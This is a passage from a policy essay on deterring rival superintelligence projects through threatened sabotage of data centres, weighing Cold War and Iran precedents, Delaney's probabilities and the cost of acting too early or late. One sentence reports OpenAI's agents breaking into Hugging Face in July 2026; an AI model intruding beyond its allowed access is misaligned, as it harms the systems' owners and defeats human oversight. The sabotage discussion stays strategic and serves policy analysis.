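A government that stops trying to build superintelligence can still use its data centre for other things, so a threat to destroy the building deters it more than a threat to spoil the training run. Suppose it values dominance at 1,000 and the finished data centre at 40 for ordinary AI services. If the rival threatens to destroy the building, carrying on is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 4 percent. If the rival threatens only to spoil the training run, the government keeps the 40 either way, and almost any chance of success is worth taking. However, the threat to destroy the building is also harder to believe.

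Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the policy would help even against a rival that couldn't be deterred. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, it might choose less risky methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They still don't believe a state would continue at all costs against such a response. But delay and warning are smaller benefits than deterrence, and they are useful only if the other governments use the extra time.

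### What states have done

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. China's programme in the 1960s is at least as relevant, because China was a much larger country than Iran and the United States chose not to attack it.

In July 1963 John F. Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help to restrain China or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials then studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan, but some doubted that they knew where all the important sites were, and thought an attack would delay China by only a few years. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike.

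The United States was photographing China's nuclear programme from the air and from space, and American intelligence had just estimated that China probably wouldn't test a bomb before the end of that year. China tested one on 16 October. Analysts had also expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium.

China then had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It now has hundreds, so a president would presumably be even more reluctant to attack today. MAIM's supporters can reply that a first Chinese bomb threatened the United States far less than superintelligence would. Johnson's advisers could accept the bomb because they expected to deter China from using it.

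Sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear program, but estimates of the delay vary. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010, or 11 percent of the machines it could have affected, according to MIRI. Obama administration officials estimated the delay at 18 months to two years, but some outside experts thought it was much shorter because Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

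Later attacks also had drawbacks. In April 2021, days after another act of sabotage at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level so far. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that this had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with international inspectors, which made its programme harder to monitor.

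Iran didn't build a bomb in the fifteen years after Stuxnet, and supporters of prevention can reasonably give sabotage some of the credit, along with sanctions and the 2015 nuclear agreement. But each attack delayed the program by between a few months and about two years, and the attackers had to keep striking, which they could do because Iran had no nuclear weapons. By early 2026 the campaign had become an open war.

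That war produced the first well-documented military strikes on large commercial data centres. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes drones, though some reports mentioned missiles. In March, drones directly hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and one that landed near a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, according to Newsmax's *Iran Hits Amazon's Gulf Data Centers, Targeting US Tech* (2026), which also reports outages at banks and payment services.

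AP nevertheless called the disruption localised and limited. Amazon groups its data centres so that others nearby can take over if one fails, and it told customers to move their work out of the region. A large training run is harder to move because it needs many thousands of chips working together. The strikes therefore suggest that a frontier project would be more fragile than a cloud service, but that a rival could recover much faster if it learned to spread training over many sites.

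Later claims are less certain. In July the Revolutionary Guard said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site in retaliation for an American attack on an Iranian nuclear plant under construction. Bahrain had not confirmed this when Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) appeared. In September Press TV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026) relayed a report that the damage in Bahrain and the UAE was beyond repair, but Press TV belongs to the Iranian state. In any case, Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, not trying to stop an AI project.

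### Would the policy make war more likely?

Arnold fears that uncertainty could push both sides towards attacking first. Each might expect the other to attack if it thinks superintelligence is close, and so decide to attack before then. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in a passage Mazarr quotes in his later essay.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these objections are to the race for superintelligence. They argue that if one country's sole possession of superintelligence is as dangerous as they think, frightened governments will consider attacking whatever their official doctrine. Talks, inspections and an agreed escalation ladder should make those governments less likely to panic. This is their best reply, but it assumes that leaders already believe in the danger. Mazarr says neither Washington nor Beijing has so far acted as if a decisive moment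 were coming. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, with no single moment that would justify a war. Announcing a doctrine of sabotage might persuade leaders that such a moment exists.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and build up resilience so that neither has to trust the promise completely. This would reassure a government that fears an attack, but do little for one that fears its rival is about to lose control of a superintelligence.

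In May 2025, Burdette and Demelash used three scenarios to study how AGI might tempt states into preventive war in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that war was improbable in absolute terms, but that a state with AGI was more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly than a state without it was to attack to prevent one. RAND published a version with the same conclusions, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

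Their finding is a problem for MAIM, which mainly expects the state behind in the race to attack. A country with a monopoly on AGI might attack with better weapons, knowing its advantage was temporary, while a country behind in the race would be gambling on an uncertain forecast. If they are right, a government that prepares only for the period before AGI could neglect the more likely war.

In his newsletter, Import AI, Jack Clark noted a dilemma in the same research. Leaders need to understand powerful AI to make good decisions, but the more they believe in it, the more tempted they may be to attack. This dilemma is unavoidable for MAIM because its threat works only on leaders who take superintelligence seriously.

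Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole argument. He takes the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, and divides it into three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives this about 70 percent.
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. He gives this about 60 percent.
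3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60 percent as well.

Multiplying them gives the chance of his descriptive conclusion, that MAIM will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone:

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$$

The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). For every three cases in which MAIM works, there would be two in which the countries are already fighting and neither gives way. Delaney's percentages are rough personal judgements, and American leaders who expected to back down might never start racing. But his 25 percent isn't the chance that a threat alone would be enough, because his second claim requires China to attack before MAIM succeeds.

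He also concludes that a slow, joint development of superintelligence under the threat of sabotage is the safest likely path, and that people should try to bring it about. One could accept his forecast and still reject this conclusion, for example because a nuclear war seems worse than American dominance. Someone who doubts the forecast could still want to make the standoff more likely if the alternative is a race that nobody can control.

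### What governments could settle now

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, paraphrased in the first column below. The other two columns apply them to the evidence above.

| Condition | What governments could do before superintelligence arrives | What they don't yet know |
|---|---|---|
| The rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the line | Agree on a provisional line for very large computing projects | Whether better algorithms will make such projects unnecessary |
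| Others can tell when it crosses the line | Count chips and develop ways to inspect data centres | Whether an inspector could recognise automated research |
| The rival knows where the line is | Hold regular talks and define terms | Whether both sides would accept the same definition |
| The threat is technically possible | Assess existing capabilities and rehearse decisions | How quickly a project could recover or move |
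| The government would carry it out | Decide who has authority and what evidence they need | Whether leaders would risk nuclear war over a forecast |
| The cost outweighs the prize | Decide what a violator would lose besides its project | How decisive superintelligence would be |
| The rival responds to costs | Study how its leaders think about AI | Who will be in charge, and how frightened they will be |

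The middle column mostly lists work that a government could begin without threatening anyone. Research on inspection seems the most useful because it would reduce both missed projects and false alarms, and Delaney recommends it whether one prefers MAIM or an American lead. Talks would also help, since a government that later made a threat would have to explain it.

The credibility of a promise to attack at a particular threshold, by contrast, depends on nearly everything in the last column. Governments can learn some of those things by testing inspections or watching how AI companies distribute their training. They may not find out how decisive superintelligence is until someone has built it. Washington could therefore prepare the means and procedures for MAIM now and tell Beijing in general terms that an uncontrolled bid for superintelligence would be unacceptable. But it doesn't yet know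 enough to commit to an automatic attack.

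## The costs of acting too early and too late

A government that starts a policy now may later find it unnecessary, while one that waits a year may find that it needed the policy and hasn't finished it. Which mistake is worse depends partly on how likely superintelligence is to arrive during the one year when the delay would matter.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a measure takes *L* years to work. A government that starts today will have it ready in *L* years, and one that starts a year from now will have it ready in *L* + 1. If superintelligence arrives before the first date, the measure is late either way. If it arrives after the second, the measure is ready either way. The delay matters only if superintelligence arrives in the year between, so

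$$\text{cost of waiting a year} = P(\text{arrival between } L \text{ and } L+1) \times \text{harm of being unready}$$

The government should wait if that cost is smaller than the value of what the extra year saves and teaches.

The simplest way to fill in the probability is to assume that superintelligence has the same chance *p* of arriving in each year, if it hasn't arrived already. For the delay to matter, *L* years have to pass without it and then it has to arrive in the next one:

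$$\text{cost} = (1-p)^L \times p \times \text{harm}$$

The figures in the table are illustrative and set the harm of being unready at 100 units.

| Annual chance of arrival | Chance that it hasn't arrived after 3 years | Cost of delaying a three-year measure | Cost of delaying a one-year measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 86% | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 25% | 42% | 10.5 | 18.8 |
| 60% | 6% | 3.8 | 24.0 |

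If the annual chance of superintelligence arriving is 60 percent, there is a 94 percent chance that it arrives before the three-year measure could be ready. Delaying that measure does little harm because it would probably have been too late anyway, but delaying a one-year measure causes a loss of 24 units. People who expect superintelligence very soon therefore have a strong reason to hurry, but only with measures that work quickly, such as a rehearsed emergency plan. Delay does the most harm when the annual chance is 25 percent for a three-year measure and about 14 percent for a six-year measure.

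Waiting also has benefits, because the government keeps its money for another year and may learn something that changes its mind. A year of research with a 1 in 4 chance of preventing a 20-unit mistake is worth about 5 units. If waiting is worth 5 units altogether, the government should start the three-year measure now when the annual chance of superintelligence arriving is between about 6 and 55 percent. Below that range, superintelligence is too unlikely to arrive in the year when an earlier start would help, and above it, superintelligence will probably arrive before the measure is ready.

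The planning range suggested earlier, a 10 to 20 percent chance by the end of 2031, is roughly 2 to 4 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. Delaying a three-year measure by a year then means a loss of 2 to 4 units. A no-regret measure passes this test easily, because waiting saves almost nothing, but a measure with serious side effects might fail it.

The model leaves a lot out. A half-built inspection system may still be of some use. A finished measure may also fail, and if it has only a 25 percent chance of working, about what Delaney gives MAIM, every cost in the table shrinks to a quarter. The annual chance is unlikely to stay constant. The model also takes the arrival date as given, although a government's policy could make its rivals work faster or slower.

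### When nobody agrees on the probability

Suppose one adviser puts the annual chance at 5 percent and another at 60. By the rule above, both would expect a loss of about 4 units from delaying a three-year measure. But if a government averaged their forecasts first, it would get 32.5 percent and an expected loss of 10 units. The apparent urgency would come entirely from the averaging, which produces a probability that neither adviser believes.

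In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), the RAND researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes called such situations deep uncertainty, meaning that people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are or how to value them. The researchers recommended testing policies against many possible futures and choosing one that does reasonably well across them, even if it isn't the best for any single forecast.

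One way to compare policies is by regret, meaning how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available. If waiting again saves 5 units, the largest regret from starting the three-year measure now, across the four annual chances in the table, is 4. It occurs at 1 percent, where the government gives up 5 units to avoid a loss of 1. The largest regret from waiting is 5.5, at 25 percent. A government that wanted to keep its largest possible regret small would therefore start now. But if waiting saved 6 units, the largest regrets would be 5 for starting and 4.5 for waiting, so the government would wait. This method doesn't require agreement on when superintelligence will arrive, but the government still has to estimate what a delay would save.

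### Too late: the Soviet bomb

American intelligence made both kinds of mistake about the Soviet Union within about ten years. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the first, which was expecting the Soviet atomic bomb too late. In October 1946 analysts forecast a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years they narrowed this range towards the later date, which made the forecast less accurate. In its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the CIA told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. Analysts repeated the 1953 date on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later. Burr (2009) found that one CIA office was still giving mid-1953 on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test.

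The "earliest possible" date was about ten months too late, even though it was meant to be cautious. According to a State Department note of July 1949, military planners wanted to be safe, so the estimate assumed that Soviet scientists would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly.

Analysts had evidence that should have worried them. From January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was producing 30 tons of distilled calcium a month for the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, had no use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. But prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union didn't have that much ore. The analysts trusted the surveys and concluded that the programme was going badly.

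The error did less harm than it might have because the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and didn't produce them in quantity until 1953. Washington had time to react, but it reacted in a hurry. In October 1949, Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States. By April 1950, partly because of the test, officials had written NSC 68, a policy paper that called for massive military spending. A government that waits too long may therefore still make a hasty commitment.

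A sabotage policy adopted a year late might be useless, because a rival that already had superintelligence would, as Mazarr puts it, have a veto over the threat. This differs from an air defence system, which can still protect a country for decades if it arrives a year late.

### Too early: the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. By 1959 Nikita Khrushchev was claiming that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs. American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, compares the intelligence estimate of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

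| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number | Main estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives an even lower count of two Soviet ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960. The United States had put its first ICBM into service in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union.

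Analysts had detected many missile tests and assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile widely. But the missile was cumbersome, so Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model. The CIA's Roland Inlow calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have required up to half a million construction workers, and nobody could find any trace of them. The Air Force replied that American spies and aircraft were missing the evidence.

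In their next full estimate, in August 1960, the agencies admitted that they couldn't positively identify a single operational launch site (State Department, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*). They still offered forecasts of 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963. Satellite photographs and a Soviet colonel who spied for the West then settled most of the argument. In the September 1961 estimate, the agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers at the time and between 75 and 125 by mid-1963 (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*). The true figure for mid-1963 was 91. In 13 months the spread of the forecasts shrank from 500 launchers to 50, though the Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250.

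This is a good example of what a government can learn by waiting. But Washington learned the truth in 1961 only because it had approved the satellites in February 1958, before it knew what they would find. Further debate over the old evidence would probably not have settled the matter. A government that wants to learn more before deciding about superintelligence has to fund the means of finding out now.

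Forecasters also don't always err in the same direction. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that after the missile gap, American forecasts regularly underestimated the size of future Soviet offensive forces. So a government can't correct its estimates of a rival's AI simply by raising or lowering them all.

### What early commitment can cost

The missile gap had lasting effects on the arms race, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021). By 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to Secretary of Defense McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* (1967). McNamara said that security depended on assuming a "worst plausible case". That is reasonable for a government that can't tell what its opponent is building, but the opponent then has to plan for the forces built on that assumption.

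It is hard to establish whether American forces made the Soviet Union build more. *The Missile Defense "Arms Race" Myth* (2021), an article in a US Air Force journal, argues that restraint achieved nothing. Between 1972 and 1982 the United States built and then dismantled its only limited homeland missile defence, while the Soviet Union increased its ICBM warheads from about 1,500 to almost 6,000. But this is a weak test of restraint, because the United States was also putting several warheads on each of its own missiles.

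With AI, even a modest reaction from a rival could outweigh the benefit of starting early. Suppose a government announces a three-year programme of threats and preparations, which alarms a rival enough to raise the annual chance of superintelligence from 5 to 8 percent. The chance that superintelligence arrives before the programme is ready then rises from 14 to 22 percent. If such an arrival does 100 units of harm, the expected harm rises by about 8 units, nearly twice the increase from a year's delay. Waiting avoids this increase only if the government uses the year to find a less alarming version of the programme.

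Early commitments can also regulate the wrong technology. The 1972 arms agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, as *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) explains, and both countries expanded their forces by adding warheads. A red line based on computing power could fail in the same way. If AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, roughly the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, a limit that takes three years to negotiate would allow systems that would have needed 27 times as much computing power when the talks began.

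A government may also lose credibility if it warns of a danger that doesn't appear. In early 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor said there was no missile gap. Senators then questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, about why the agency had changed its "yardstick". Dulles's new estimate was still far too high, but many of his critics thought it was too low. An administration that had tied a public threat to a date for superintelligence would face similar suspicion whenever it revised the date, and a rival might also take its next warning less seriously.

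False alarms do much less harm when they lead to quiet checks than when they lead to threats. The system that detected the Soviet bomb test had already raised 111 alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes, whereas no government could issue 111 mistaken threats to bomb a data centre. Technicians checked the 112th alert in the same way as the others and found that it came from the bomb test.

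### Waiting for a trigger

Planners can avoid choosing between now and later by deciding in advance which event will start each measure. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed this idea for water management in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). Planners map out several sequences of measures, work out what conditions would make each measure inadequate, and watch for signs that those conditions are approaching. Under London's similar long-term flood plan, officials track the sea level, among other things, and can bring forward or postpone the decision on a new barrier. This works well because the sea rises slowly compared with the time it takes to build a barrier, and because nobody can hide the rise.

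For AI, people have proposed or published several measures that could serve as triggers.

| Possible trigger | Who would measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A training run above a set size, as in the EU's AI Act | The developer, or outsiders who estimate it from chips and electricity use | Better algorithms make the limit obsolete |
| Expert-level skill in hacking or virology | Government testing institutes, if developers hand over their models | Ordinary commercial models may cross it |
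| The share of AI research that AI leads, as in Anthropic's index | The company, using its own models | Outsiders can't check it, and other companies count differently |
| A measured speed-up in AI research, as in METR's report on Anthropic | An outside evaluator, if the company agrees | The estimate ran from 1.3 to 3 times |
| A serious accident or loss of control | Victims and investigators | The harm has already happened |

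RAND's exercises combine the last of these with the idea of monitoring. In the series by Predd and colleagues, each scenario is both an emergency and a sign that transformative AI is getting closer. But a real accident is an ambiguous sign. Governments still disagree, for example, about what response was warranted when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Measurement is also harder when companies know the consequences of the result. If a company expects restrictions or foreign sabotage once AI leads half of its research, it has a reason to define "leads" narrowly. Washington would have even less control over how a Chinese company counted.

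A trigger helps only if enough time remains after it:

$$\text{warning time} > \text{time to notice} + \text{time to agree} + \text{remaining lead time}$$

Even a well-chosen trigger could come too late in a fast takeoff. In the 17-month takeoff described earlier, AI research would be only about 70 percent faster after nine months. If evaluators noticed the acceleration then, and governments took three months to confirm it and agree on a response, five months would be left. The 1963 hotline took ten months. In the six-month version, which starts with a sudden jump in speed, superintelligence would arrive before anyone had noticed the acceleration.

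Delaney is more optimistic that a rival would notice an intelligence explosion. He expects it to be slow enough to detect and respond to, especially early on, when a company is first expanding automated research. He concedes that China might be blindsided if American progress were too fast, and that it could understand American AI accurately and still fail to foresee where it would lead. American analysts had that problem in 1947, when they knew about the calcium but misjudged what it meant.

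The two Cold War errors suggest that governments should take cheap measures on weak evidence but make threats only on strong evidence. The Bitterfeld reports came 31 months before the Soviet atomic test. If officials had agreed beforehand to start work on a detection system when they learned of unexplained shipments of nuclear material, they could have begun in early 1947 instead of that September, whatever the geologists thought. The 1957 missile test was a good reason to speed up work on spy satellites, which could show whether the Soviets went on to deploy missiles, but it was weak evidence that hundreds were coming.

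For measures that would take longer to implement than a fast takeoff would last, a government could instead set a date for starting work and postpone it only if outside evaluators found good evidence that AI research was slowing down. Companies that wanted the postponement would then have a reason to give the evaluators access.
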